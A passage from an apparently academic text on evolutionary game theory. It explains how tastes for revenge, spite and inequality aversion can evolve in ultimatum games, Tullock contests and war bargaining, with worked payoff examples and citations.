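*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found a similar pattern. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected less often when the sum was larger, but some still reject unfair offers when the stakes are high. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006) cites experiments in Indonesia and Slovakia in which the sum was worth several months' wages and the results were roughly the same.

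*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) brings together several such reviews. The average offer is 41.5%, and the lowest share responders will accept averages 27.1%. Across 97 studies, the most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less. The rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise, from very high for the lowest offers to about 4% for offers of half or more. Average offers are also fairly similar across experiments. According to Schank and Miller, nearly 92% of the averages that Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021) collected for *Social preferences across different populations* lie between 34% and 57%.

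A proposer who can't tell responders apart has a reason to offer more than the average responder demands. Schank and Miller find it puzzling that people offer so much more, since a stingier proposer could apparently exploit the gap. Suppose the share of responders who refuse falls in a straight line from 100% at an offer of zero to 0% at an offer of half. The average responder then demands 25%, and a proposer who offers x, up to half, keeps 1 − x with probability 2x. Offering 25% earns 0.375 on average, offering 40% earns 0.48, and offering half earns 0.5. A proposer who cares only about money should therefore offer half, which makes the refusals harder to explain than the offers.

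### A lone refuser in a small population

Huck and Oechssler's explanation doesn't require players to see each other's preferences or proposers to be generous. In a population of fixed size N, everyone plays the mini ultimatum game with everyone else twice, once in each role. Some players are vengeful and refuse the small offer e, and the rest accept anything. Players know how many of each type there are, but not which type they are facing, so each proposer chooses one offer for all encounters. A fair offer is best for the proposer if those who accept anything make up no more than 1/(2 − e) of the other players.

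Nobody plays against themselves, so an accepter faces one accepter fewer than a vengeful player does. This is why there are three cases: everyone makes fair offers, only the accepters do, or nobody does. With e = 0.1 and N = 10, the average material payoffs per game are:

| Vengeful players | Who makes fair offers | Accepter's payoff | Vengeful player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0.894 | 0.950 |
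| 4 | Nobody | 0.578 | 0.633 |
| 5 | Accepters only | 0.750 | 0.806 |
| 6 to 9 | Everyone | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the vengeful type surprisingly spreads without a commitment effect, since a single vengeful player doesn't change anyone's offer. That player refuses nine offers of 0.1, giving up 0.9 in total, while each of the nine proposers loses 1.9. Everyone now earns less than the 1 per game they earned before the vengeful player arrived, but the vengeful player has lost the least. Selection depends on who earns more, so this smaller loss gives the vengeful type an advantage.

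In a population of 40, the vengeful player refuses 39 offers and gives up 3.9, while each of the others still loses only 1.9. The vengeful player now earns 0.95 and the others earn about 0.976. The two losses are equal when e(N − 1) = 2 − e, which gives

N = 2/e.

With e = 0.1, the limit is 20 players. In any smaller population, vengeful players earn more than accepters as long as anyone makes unfair offers, so every payoff-monotone process leads to fair offers. In a population at or above the limit, the outcome depends on how many players are vengeful at the start. In a population of 40, for example, if at least 20 players start out vengeful, everyone makes fair offers and both types earn the same. If 18 or fewer do, everyone makes unfair offers and the vengeful type dies out. This is consistent with Poulsen's finding that selection removes hidden toughness in the ultimatum game, since the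 vengeful players' advantage comes entirely from the small population.

The limit on the number of players is very strict for the offers that people refuse in laboratories. The result requires fewer than ten players for an offer of a tenth of the pie (e = 0.2), and fewer than four for a quarter (e = 0.5). Huck and Oechssler point out that for any population size there is an e small enough for the result to hold, and that people who have acquired a taste for revenge will act on it even when it doesn't benefit them. That could explain why people also refuse larger offers. But players with any revenge parameter above e earn the same, so selection through tiny offers wouldn't determine how large an offer people refuse.

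The result also requires everyone to play both roles, as in Huck and Oechssler's model, so that a vengeful responder's refusals hurt its rivals. In Herold's model of temporary groups, proposers and responders are separate, so the refusals hurt the proposers but not the rival responders.

### Many small groups

Human populations have rarely had fewer than 20 members, so Huck and Oechssler also divide a larger population into groups. People play only within their group, and types that earn more multiply faster. A group splits when it reaches a maximum size, and people occasionally change type or move to another group.

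If the maximum group size is below 2/e, almost all offers are fair in the long run, whatever the starting point, provided mutations are rare enough. If the maximum is 2/e or more, groups in which everyone makes fair offers can persist, and so can groups in which everyone makes unfair offers and accepts them.

The proof is based on the number of mutations needed to get from one kind of group to the other. One vengeful mutant is enough to start the change in a group of accepters, because the mutant earns more than they do. Going back takes at least two mutations. In a group of ten with six vengeful members, a single mutation leaves five, who earn 0.806 while the accepters earn 0.75, so the number of vengeful members recovers.

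This part of the proof compares earnings only within a group, although in the model people compete with the whole population. A lone vengeful player in a group of ten earns 0.95, which is more than the other nine earn but less than the 1 earned by members of groups where nobody refuses. In a group of two or three, the accepters face too few other accepters to risk an unfair offer, while the vengeful player can still make unfair offers to them. The vengeful player then earns 1.45, more than anyone in a group without refusers. Vengefulness therefore seems most likely to start in very small groups.

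Unfair offers are unprofitable if roughly a majority of a group is vengeful. The others need not be, which fits the fact that some responders in experiments accept very little. Huck and Oechssler acknowledge that players would need to know a lot about their group, but they conjecture that the result would still hold if people noticed changes one period late.

### Why drift undoes fairness when strategies evolve directly

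Once everyone makes fair offers, the numbers of accepters and vengeful players can drift. But in a small group where preferences evolve, some proposers switch to unfair offers as soon as there are too few vengeful players. Vengeful players then earn more than accepters again, and their numbers recover.

When fixed strategies evolve, proposers can't react in this way, so the drift can let unfair offers take over, and returning to fair offers then takes two mutations. In a group of ten where everyone makes and accepts unfair offers, a mutant who refuses them earns 0.95 while the others earn 0.894, so refusing spreads. But if refusers took over the whole group before a second mutant began making fair offers, everyone would reject every offer and earn nothing.

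By contrast, a group can shift from fair to unfair offers through a series of single mutations, none of which selection acts against. When mutations are rare, the group therefore makes unfair offers almost all the time.

### Fair splits are no more efficient than unfair ones

Fair and unfair offers are equally good for the group if responders accept them, so group benefit can't explain why fair offers win. A player who takes both roles gets 1 + 1 from two fair splits and 1.9 + 0.1 from two unfair ones, which is an average of 1 per game either way. The same is true of any other split that responders accept. Newcomers who recognised each other and split the pie evenly would earn no more than incumbents who split it unevenly, so the secret handshake would give them no advantage.

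Refusals lower the group's earnings because they waste the whole pie. In the group of ten, average earnings fall from 1 to 0.9 when one member is vengeful and to 0.6 when four are. They return to 1 only when everyone makes fair offers, so the group earns less during the shift to fair offers and ends up no richer than before. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) likewise conclude in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the fairness norm in this game doesn't really benefit the group, which rules out explaining it by competition between groups.

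### Noise instead of revenge

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) presents a model that produces offers well above the minimum without assuming that anyone has a taste for revenge. Proposers offer between 1 and 40 units of a pie of 40, and each responder has a lowest acceptable offer. People learn by trial and error, so strategies that earn more become more common. But a small fraction of people keep mistaking the game for a different one and adopt an arbitrary strategy. This fraction, called the noise level, can differ between proposers and responders.

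Gale and colleagues started their simulations with every strategy equally common. The offer on which proposers settled depended mainly on which side was noisier:

| Responders' noise level compared with proposers' | Usual offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| A tenth | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth | 1 |

A responder who would refuse an offer of 4 units loses payoff only when a proposer makes that offer. Once most proposers have learned to offer more, this rarely happens, so selection against such responders is weak. Noise keeps adding new refusers, and there can be enough of them to make low offers unprofitable. If proposers are much noisier than responders, they make low offers often enough for selection to eliminate the refusers.

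There is some reason to expect responders to be noisier than proposers. When a responder refuses an offer of 1 unit, the responder loses 1 and the proposer loses 39. People have less reason to learn from mistakes that lose them little, and Gale and colleagues show that responders can end up noisier if noise depends on how much is lost by a mistake.

The mutations in Huck and Oechssler's model don't favour either role, which is one reason their version with fixed strategies doesn't lead to fair offers. Huck and Oechssler also point out that, in the two-offer version of Gale and colleagues' model, the unfair outcome is stable at all noise levels, so the result depends on where people start. Gale and colleagues reply, in effect, that people come to the laboratory with habits from everyday bargaining, where power is usually more evenly balanced.

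But even with very noisy responders, the usual offer is only 9 out of 40 (22.5%), about half of what proposers offer in experiments. Akdeniz and van Veelen raise two further objections.

The first concerns how mutation works. Someone who picks a lowest acceptable offer at random from the whole range will pick half the pie on average. Selection keeps most responders' demands well below that, so a random mutation tends to raise them. Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these mutations with small steps up or down from a person's current strategy. Offers and demands fell considerably, and only much higher mutation rates brought them back to the same level. Most of the original effect therefore came from this upward bias, and much less came from the fact that responders lose little by their mistakes.

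The second, more general objection concerns responders' demands, meaning the lowest offers they will accept. If refusing only costs a responder money, and only noise keeps refusers in the population, the most common demand should be zero and higher demands should be steadily rarer. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies that asked responders for their lowest acceptable offer. More answers lay between a quarter and half of the pie than below a quarter. In other experiments, where responders replied to actual offers, they rejected the lowest ones more than half of the time. Someone who wanted money and sometimes made mistakes would reject a positive offer less than half of the time.

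This seems to me strong evidence that refusers must gain something, at least compared with their rivals. In Huck and Oechssler's model, small groups provide such a gain, but the model allows only two possible offers, so it can't predict how demands are distributed. Akdeniz and van Veelen favour a commitment effect, in which proposers sometimes find out what a responder would accept.

### Groups with a limit on reproduction

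Schank and Miller combine small groups with a minimum wait between births. In their simulations, agents play the ultimatum game for resources and need a certain amount to have a child. Children inherit offers and lowest acceptable offers, with occasional mutations.

With or without a waiting time, average offers in one large, mixed population settled at about 10% or 20%, depending on the starting strategies. In groups, average offers reached about 30% without the waiting time and were close to or above 40% with it. In the groups with the waiting time, the gap between what agents offered and the least they would accept was 16 to 20 percentage points, slightly wider than in the experiments.

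Schank and Miller explain generous offers by comparing what a proposer loses by giving with what is lost in a rejection. A stingy proposer who collects resources faster can't have children any sooner, so stinginess gains little. But a rejection destroys resources that both agents need, and a group with many rejections has fewer children. A generous offer reduces the risk that a demanding partner will reject it.

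This explains generous offers better than it explains why the demanding partners remain. The result also depends on how much food there is. When agents needed 8% to 10% more food than they could expect to collect in the waiting time, and the waiting time was long, average offers fell almost to the level seen with no waiting time. When they needed less than they could expect to collect, offers also fell in most of the larger groups, but in some of the smallest groups they rose as high as 87%.

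### One preference for several games

So far, the success of a taste for revenge has depended on a single game. But people have much the same preferences in many kinds of dealings, and a preference that helps in one may hurt in another. Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, therefore have people play both an ultimatum game, in which the proposer can offer any share of a pie of size 1, and the dictator game, in which the receiver has to take whatever the proposer gives.

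Each person has a visible dislike of inequality, i, which applies in both the ultimatum and dictator games. A responder offered a share y, which would leave 1 − y for the proposer, refuses if the displeasure of being behind, i√(1 − 2y), is larger than y. Someone with i = 1 refuses anything below about 41%. Proposers also dislike being ahead. In one version of the model, they lose i/4 times the square of the difference between the two shares, so as dictators they give nothing if i is at most 1, and (i − 1)/(2i) if it is larger.

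A stronger dislike of inequality, measured by i, brings a player better offers in the ultimatum game. Until i reaches 1, it doesn't reduce what the player keeps in the dictator game. Above 1, offers improve only slightly, and dictators start giving money away. If ultimatum games make up less than about 80% of all encounters, i therefore settles at 1. Proposers then keep 59% in the ultimatum game and everything in the dictator game.

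If ultimatum games are more common than that, the dislike grows stronger and dictators, whose offers cannot be refused, begin to share. When ultimatum games make up about 83% of encounters, for example, Güth and Napel's formula gives i = 2, so responders insist on 47% and dictators give away a quarter.

The exact form of the preference also matters. In another version of the model, each further increase in inequality bothers proposers less than the last. Proposers who dislike inequality strongly enough then switch directly to an equal split, which lowers their payoff, so selection stops at i = 0.35. The ultimatum split is 75% to 25%, dictators give nothing, and the mix of games makes no difference.

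If a dislike of being behind and a dislike of being ahead can evolve separately, the first grows strong and the second stays too weak to affect behaviour. Güth and Napel find the same when they add a third person who gets a share but has no say. The proposer and responder end up with nearly half each and the third person with nothing. In experiments with this game, the proposer and responder also take almost the whole pie.

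But a dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't fully explain why people reject offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen point to evidence that rejections depend on whether a person or a computer chose the offer. Berninghaus and colleagues describe an experiment in which the proposer could offer 20% or one alternative. Responders rejected the 20% most often when the alternative was an equal split and least often when it was to offer nothing, though some rejected it even then. The 20% offer gave both players the same amounts each time, but it looked meaner when the proposer could have split the money equally.

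Berninghaus and colleagues therefore repeat Güth and Napel's exercise with preferences that take intentions into account. One number, ρ, measures how strongly a person wants to return kindness and unkindness. A second number, between 0 and 1, measures how much an unequal outcome matters to that person when nobody intended it. Only ρ affects behaviour in the ultimatum game. A self-interested proposer offers about 29% to a responder with ρ = 1, 41% to one with ρ = 4 and 45% to one with ρ = 8. In the dictator game, the receiver makes no choice and so can't have been kind or unkind. A dictator gives something only if the product of the two numbers is more than 1.

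Selection can therefore keep raising ρ as long as the second number falls enough to keep their product at or below 1. Someone with ρ = 8 can still keep everything as a dictator if the second number is no more than 1/8. In the long run, people want very strongly to repay unkindness and care very little about equality as such. They split the pie almost equally in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game.

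People may not be able to switch off their concern for equality so completely. If the second number can't fall below 1/4, ρ settles at 4, and the ultimatum split is again about 59% to 41%. Dictators still give nothing unless ultimatum games make up more than about 89% of encounters. Above that share, ρ rises to the highest level the model allows, and people split the pie almost equally in both games.

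Both models assume that proposers can see how a responder feels about unfairness. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that it would be enough for proposers to see this occasionally, or be able to find it out at a reasonable cost.

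## Spite in small populations and contests

Selection depends on how an agent's earnings compare with those of the rest of the population, so an agent can gain an advantage either by earning more or by making the others earn less. In a small group of ultimatum players, a single player who refuses offers can therefore gain an advantage, even though nobody anticipates the refusal or makes a better offer. The same can happen in any game where one agent can hurt another.

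Suppose ten people earn 10 each, and one of them gives up 0.5 to destroy 5 of another person's earnings. The destroyer now earns 9.5, which is less than before but more than the average of 9.44 among the other nine. In a population of 100, the same act leaves the destroyer with 9.5 and the others with an average of 9.95, so the destroyer falls behind.

A lone spiteful mutant has an advantage in a small population because everyone else may meet it and be harmed, while it meets only harmless opponents. In a large population this hardly matters, because the others almost never meet the mutant.

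### The weight of −1/(N − 1)

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, adapted evolutionary stability to finite populations. He tests whether a single mutant, the smallest possible invasion, earns more than the incumbents do in its presence.

Suppose N agents meet in random pairs, and w(x, y) is again the material payoff from using x against y. Everyone uses y except one mutant, who uses x. The mutant always meets an incumbent and earns w(x, y). An incumbent meets the mutant with probability 1/(N − 1) and another incumbent the rest of the time, so its average payoff is

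w(y, x)/(N − 1) + w(y, y)·(N − 2)/(N − 1).

The second term doesn't depend on what the mutant does. The mutant's lead over the incumbents is therefore largest when x maximises

w(x, y) − w(y, x)/(N − 1).

If y maximises this expression, no mutant can do better than the others, and y is stable. A stable agent therefore acts as if it put a weight of −1/(N − 1) on its opponent's payoff. If all N play one game together, the same weight applies to each of the other players, because a mutant then has to beat the average of the N − 1 others. The weight is −1 in a population of two, −1/9 in a population of ten and about −0.01 in a population of 100.

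The biologist W. D. Hamilton described this pressure towards spite in 1970, in *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*. In a population of N, an act that causes the actor a loss of c and the victims a total loss of d puts the actor ahead of the others on average if d is more than (N − 1)c. The victims' total loss therefore has to be more than the actor's own loss in a population of two, and more than nine times that loss in a population of ten.

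The derivation assumes that incumbents don't change their behaviour when the mutant arrives. This is reasonable if strategies are fixed, or if preferences are hidden and nobody notices a single newcomer. When N is very large, the weight is close to zero, which agrees with the earlier result that selection favours self-interest when preferences are hidden.

Spite of this kind can be as strong as the spite that evolves when preferences are visible. In the effort game with k = 1 and b = −1, a population of four with hidden preferences has a stable weight of −1/3, the same as a large population with visible preferences. But when efforts are complements, visible preferences lead to altruism, while the small-population weight is negative for both complements and substitutes.

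### Refusing less than 1/N of the pie

A responder who refuses a share s of a pie of size 1 loses s, and the proposer loses 1 − s. Spread over the N − 1 other members of the population, the proposer's loss lowers their average by (1 − s)/(N − 1). Refusing puts the responder ahead if this is more than s, which simplifies to

s < 1/N.

In the mini ultimatum game, the pie is 2 and the small offer is e, so s is e/2 and the condition becomes N < 2/e. Huck and Oechssler found the same limit.

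A responder gains relative to the average person by refusing any offer smaller than the share each person would get if the whole population divided the pie equally, because the responder then loses less than average when the pie disappears. This threshold is 50% of the pie in a population of two and 2% in a population of 50.

Konrad and Morath (2016), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, apply Schaffer's test to take-it-or-leave-it offers when one side may know something the other doesn't. They find that responders refuse offers that would leave them materially better off than no deal, and that proposers may offer more than self-interested ones would. Overall, trade is less likely and more of the possible gains are lost. Deals can fail even if the responder has no private information.

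A made-up example shows how the 1/N rule can make bargaining fail. Suppose the population is ten, and the pie is worth either 1 or 30 with equal probability, but only the proposer knows which. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, while one who follows the 1/N rule wants a tenth of the pie. If both kinds of proposer make the same offer, this responder wants at least 1.55, a tenth of the average pie, which is more than the whole small pie is worth. Responders can't always accept a lower offer such as 0.1, because proposers with the large pie would then make it too. They therefore reject some low offers, and some of the small pies are lost.

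Konrad and Morath point out that an observer might attribute the same behaviour to favouritism towards one's own group or a wish to punish selfish proposers. An observer therefore can't tell from refusals alone whether a small population produced them.

### Spending on a prize

Bargainers can also fight over the pie. Economist Gordon Tullock proposed a standard model of such contests in 1980 to study lobbying. N rivals compete for a prize V, such as a licence that only one firm can have. Each chooses how much to spend and can't recover the money, win or lose. A player's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

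A player who spends x while each of the others spends y has a material payoff of

V·x/(x + (N − 1)y) − x.

If everyone is spending y and one player spends slightly more, that player's chance of winning rises at the rate (N − 1)/(N²y). A self-interested player stops where V times this rate equals 1, since another unit of spending then brings in exactly one unit. The Nash effort is therefore

(N − 1)V/N².

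A player who has to beat the others' average gains more from winning, because any increase in the player's chance of winning lowers the others' average chance by 1/(N − 1) as much. The prize is effectively worth V + V/(N − 1), or NV/(N − 1). Substituting this for V gives the stable effort, V/N. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, describes the same shortcut and shows that it also works for other kinds of contest.

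For a prize of 100, the stable effort is 50 with two players, compared with a Nash effort of 25. With ten players, the stable effort is 10 and the Nash effort is 9.

When two self-interested players spend 25 each, both earn 25 on average. If one raises spending to 50, that player wins two times out of three and earns 16.7, while the other earns 8.3. The aggressive player gives up a third of the original payoff but earns twice as much as the rival. Spending 50 is stable for the same reason. If both players spend 50, they earn nothing on average. A player who cut back to 25 would earn 8.3, but the rival would earn 16.7, so selection would favour the rival.

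### When the spending exceeds the prize

In this contest, the stable players together spend the value of the prize, however many there are. Tullock's general model raises each player's spending to the power r before calculating the shares, so when r is above 1, someone who spends twice as much as a rival has more than twice the rival's chance of winning. For r up to N/(N − 1), the Nash effort is (N − 1)rV/N² and the stable effort is rV/N. Total stable spending is then rV, which is more than the prize when r is above 1.

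In a Tullock contest with two players, a prize of 100 and r = 1.5, self-interested players spend 37.5 each and earn 12.5 on average. Players using the evolutionarily stable strategy spend 75 each and lose 25 on average. Together they spend 150, more than the prize is worth, which Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004) call overdissipation in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*.

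It is hard to see why anyone would keep playing such a contest when staying out would earn zero. But a player who stays out falls behind the rival, who still spends 75, is now certain to win the 100, and so earns 25. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that if imitation produces the result, people must copy behaviour that can leave them worse off than not taking part.

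Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, illustrates the difficulty with four players in two separate games. A mutant in the first game loses 1 and its opponent loses 10, while both players in the second game earn 2. The three incumbents average −2, so the mutant passes Schaffer's test. But to copy the mutant, the players in the second game would have to give up a profitable strategy for one that made a loss. Ireland therefore also considers a stricter test that counts only mutants who avoid a loss. When firms choose how much to produce, they earn zero profit under the stricter test in cases where they would all make losses under Schaffer's test.

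The stricter test makes less difference in an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays their bid. Under Leininger's shortcut, two bidders competing for a prize of 100 each bid a random amount between 0 and 200. Half of these bids would lose money even if they won, and each bidder loses 50 on average. Ireland rules out bids that are sure to lose money, but finds that this changes the pattern of bids and does not reduce the expected losses.

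Shunda (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests*, finds that if only the winner pays, stable players still bid more than self-interested ones but never more than the prize is worth. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests with stochastic participation*, let players decide whether to pay to enter a contest. Stable players enter more often than self-interested ones and spend more once in, and they can overdissipate the prize even if large efforts aren't disproportionately effective.

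Leininger later questioned the term overdissipation. If the prize comes out of a limited stock that the players would otherwise share, the losers lose something when someone else wins, and the amount at stake is NV/(N − 1). Stable players never spend more than this in total. In the example with r = 1.5, the stake is 200 and the two players spend 150. This view is sensible for animals competing for territory. It fits a government licence less well, since losing bidders don't have to pay for the winner's profits, and with an outside prize of 100 the players would still be 50 poorer between them.

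### Evolved preferences in two-player contests

In the models behind all these results, strategies evolve. Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, asks whether the results change if preferences evolve instead and players can see each other's preferences. Pairs drawn from a population of N play a Tullock contest with r = 1, and each player may put any weight between −1 and 1 on the opponent's payoff.

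Suppose the prize is 100 and a self-interested player meets a spiteful one who puts a weight of −1 on the other's payoff, and so cares only about the difference between their payoffs. The self-interested player spends 22.2 and earns 11.1, while the spiteful player spends 44.4 and earns 22.2. The spiteful player earns more than its opponent, but less than the 25 that two self-interested players would each have earned. The spiteful type therefore takes over in a population of two, where only beating the other player counts, but dies out in a very large population, where self-interested players earn more from each other than it earns from them.

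Between these extremes, Leininger finds a stable weight of −1/(N − 1), as in Schaffer's rule. Players with that weight spend N/(N − 1) times the Nash effort, as they would if strategies evolved directly.

This is consistent with the theorem by Heifetz and colleagues that some visible bias is advantageous in almost every game, even in a large population, because the two-player contest is one of the exceptions. When both players spend 25, a self-interested opponent has almost no reason to react to a small change. If one player spends 26, the other's best reply is 24.99, and even at 30 it is 24.8. Because the opponent barely reacts, a visible bias gains nothing, and the small population is the only source of spite.

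The exception holds only when there are exactly two contestants. With three, the formula for best replies implies that if the first player spends slightly more, each self-interested opponent cuts its own spending by about a fifth of that increase. A visible taste for winning would then also have a commitment effect, and some of it could survive in a large population.

Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, show that two contestants can only lose materially from mutual spite (negative weights on each other's payoffs) and can only gain from mutual altruism (positive weights). In a population of four, where the stable weight is −1/3, contestants each spend 33.3 and earn 16.7, instead of the 25 they would earn without spite.

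When groups rather than individuals compete, spite towards outsiders can go together with kindness to insiders. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, apply Schaffer's test to two rival groups and find a set of stable combinations, in which more in-group altruism can make up for less out-group spite. This makes sense if selection acts on how hard people fight, since someone may fight hard out of love for their own side or hatred of the other.

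### Refusing peace

When bargaining fails, a contest often follows, so a taste for relative success affects which settlements people accept. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) models bargaining and contests together. Players, who could be the leaders of neighbouring states, form random pairs in a population of N. Each pair can accept or reject one fixed division of a prize worth 1. If they reject it, they may have to fight a Tullock contest in which one side may be stronger. A side with strength b, facing a rival with strength 1 − b, wins with probability b when both spend the same amount.

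Self-interested players would each spend b(1 − b) on the fight. The side with strength b would be left with b² on average, so it accepts any peaceful share of at least b². Under Schaffer's test, the smallest acceptable share rises to

b·[1 + (N − 2)b]/(N − 1).

Between equals, b is 1/2. Self-interested players accept a quarter or more, so both sides agree to any division between 25:75 and 75:25. Each side insists on at least 28% in a population of ten and at least a third in a population of four. In a population of two, only an even split avoids a fight.

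Suppose a player in a population of four can have 0.3 of the prize in peace. If stable players fight, each spends a third of the prize and is left with 1/6 on average. Fighting therefore lowers the player's payoff by about 0.13 and the rival's by about 0.53, from 0.7 to 1/6. Averaged over the other three members of the population, the rival's loss is about 0.18 each, which is more than the player loses. So the player prefers war, even though it leaves both sides worse off and cannot bring a better offer.

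When one side is twice as strong as the other, with b at 2/3 and 1/3, self-interested players would accept an even split, since the stronger side requires only 44%. In a population of four, the stronger side requires at least 52% and the weaker side at least 19%. An even split would then lead to war, but both sides would accept a division of 2/3 to 1/3. Konrad and Morath conclude that an imbalance of power doesn't make war more likely as long as the settlement reflects it.

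States don't have offspring, so the model needs another form of selection. The 2013 version suggests that governments copy those that have done better. The published version, *Evolutionary determinants of war (2015)*, suggests instead that successful leaders keep making decisions the same way, while unsuccessful ones lose office or try something new. Both seem possible, but voters who judge a government by whether their own lives have improved would remove leaders who start wasteful wars, even if those wars hurt the neighbouring country more.

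*Evolutionary determinants of war* also cites two laboratory experiments. In one, by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, stronger players often rejected an even split and fought, though this lowered their earnings considerably. The balanced version corresponds to a strength of b = 0.6, at which the formula predicts that a player will refuse an even split in a population of two but accept as little as 44% in a population of four. In the other experiment, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, equally strong players rejected 30% of the prize, and the resulting fights left both sides with about 12% on average. The formula predicts this refusal only in populations of two or four.

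The experiments are good evidence that people will give up money to avoid falling behind others, but weaker evidence that selection in small populations is the reason. Such selection could explain refusals like these only if the populations were much smaller than any in which people are likely to have acquired their preferences.

### How quickly the effect fades

Hehenkamp and colleagues also solved the contest for n players drawn at random from a population of N. The stable effort with r = 1 is

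V·(n − 1)/n² × N/(N − 1).

The first part is the Nash effort in a contest of n players. The second is the extra spending due to spite, and it depends only on the size of the population. For a prize of 100, the efforts are:

| Population (N) | Everyone in one contest: Nash | Everyone in one contest: stable | Pairs: Nash | Pairs: stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 | 25 | 33.3 |
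| 10 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 25.3 |

Spite doubles each player's effort in a population of two. It raises effort by a third in a population of four, by 11% in a population of ten and by 1% in a population of 100. Doubling a population that is already fairly large roughly halves the effect.

Spite reduces earnings differently in the two kinds of contest. When everyone competes for one prize, self-interested players earn V/N² each, and spite reduces this to zero, whatever the size of the population. With ten players and a prize of 100, each loses only 1, because ordinary competition has already used up most of the prize. Self-interested players earn more when they meet in pairs, and spite reduces those earnings by a smaller share as the population grows. In a population of ten, stable players who meet in pairs earn 22.2 each instead of 25.

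What counts as the population depends on whose success selection compares. Ireland illustrates this with markets that each have n firms, where every firm chooses how much to produce and then compares its profit with those of all N firms across the markets. A firm that produces more drives down the price for its direct rivals but does nothing to firms elsewhere. The stable profit margin, as a share of the price, is

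(N − n)/[(N − 1)·n·ε],

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to the price. Suppose each market has two firms and ε = 2. Self-interested firms would have a margin of 25%. If the two firms are the only ones in the comparison, the margin is zero, because each is willing to ruin its own profit to ruin the other's. The margin is 16.7% if there is one more market like theirs, 22.2% if there are ten firms in all and 24.7% if there are 100.

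Wider competition can therefore lower or raise prices. Adding firms to a market lowers them, both through ordinary competition and because each firm can hurt more rivals at once. But prices rise when the comparison includes more markets, because a firm that hurts its neighbour falls behind all the firms that neither of them can affect. Two shops on an island may cut prices until they have no profit left if each owner looks only at the other, but an investor who also owns shops on the mainland will see that the shop that started the price war is doing worse than those.

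Small populations and commitment can also reinforce each other, as when firms hire managers who are known to care about size or market share. Ireland finds that even when every firm has chosen the manager who brings it the most profit, a firm with a still more aggressive manager can get ahead of the others. This does not happen when direct rivals make up a negligible part of the comparison, because only the commitment effect then remains.

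## Partly visible preferences and the cost of detecting them

A firm that hires an aggressive manager can scare off its rivals only if they know what the manager wants, and they may know this in some deals but not others. Let p be the probability that an agent sees its opponent's preferences before choosing. When p is 1, a commitment changes what opponents do and newcomers can recognise each other. When p is 0, neither happens. Most real bargaining falls in between, so how visible must a stubborn preference be to succeed?

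In the mini ultimatum game, vengeful preferences may spread even if proposers can rarely see them. Suppose the small offer e is 0.1, and a few vengeful responders, who reject it, enter a large population of responders who accept anything. Proposers see a responder's type with probability p. If they see that the responder is vengeful, they offer 1. If they can't see the type, they offer 0.1, because nearly everyone accepts it. Vengeful responders therefore earn 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while the others always earn 0.1, so the vengeful type spreads if p is above 0.1. Once more than 9/19 of responders are vengeful, proposers who can't see the type also offer 1. The vengeful type still earns more, because proposers offer only 0.1 to responders they see are not vengeful.

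In general, p has to be larger than e. For an offer of a quarter of the pie, e is 0.5, so proposers would have to recognise a vengeful responder more than half the time. Recognising them only occasionally could explain why people refuse trivial offers, but not why they refuse a quarter of the pie.

### When recognition sometimes fails

Dekel and colleagues also studied values of p between 0 and 1. In this version of their model, each player independently sees the opponent's type with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about it. They prove three results about outcomes in which everyone uses the same strategy without randomising:

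- If the outcome is inefficient, it is unstable when p is close enough to 1.
- If the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the material game, it is unstable when p is close enough to 0.
- If the outcome is efficient and a strict equilibrium, it is stable at every p.

The even split in the three-demand game is efficient and a strict equilibrium, so it can last however well or badly people see each other's preferences. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also efficient, but it isn't an equilibrium, so it can last only if people see each other's preferences often enough. With the earlier payoffs, a defector earns 4 from every cooperator who doesn't see its type and at least 1 from everyone else. Its average payoff is therefore at least 4 − 3p, which is more than the cooperators' 3 whenever p is below 1/3.

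Inefficient outcomes can be unstable even when p is nowhere near 1. Dekel and colleagues show this with a coordination game in which a player earns:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays A | 6 | 0 |
| Plays B | 5 | 2 |

Suppose everyone plays B and earns 2. This is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable when preferences are hidden. Now let in a few mutants who are indifferent among all outcomes. They play A when they recognise another mutant, and B otherwise. When two mutants meet, they recognise each other with probability p² and earn 6 each. With probability (1 − p)², neither recognises the other and they earn 2 each. If only one recognises the other, that one plays A and gets nothing, while the other plays B and gets 5. A mutant's average payoff from meeting another mutant is therefore

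6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p + 3p².

This is more than 2 for any positive p. Mutants and incumbents earn 2 from each other, so the mutants do better than the incumbents even if they recognise each other only one time in a hundred.

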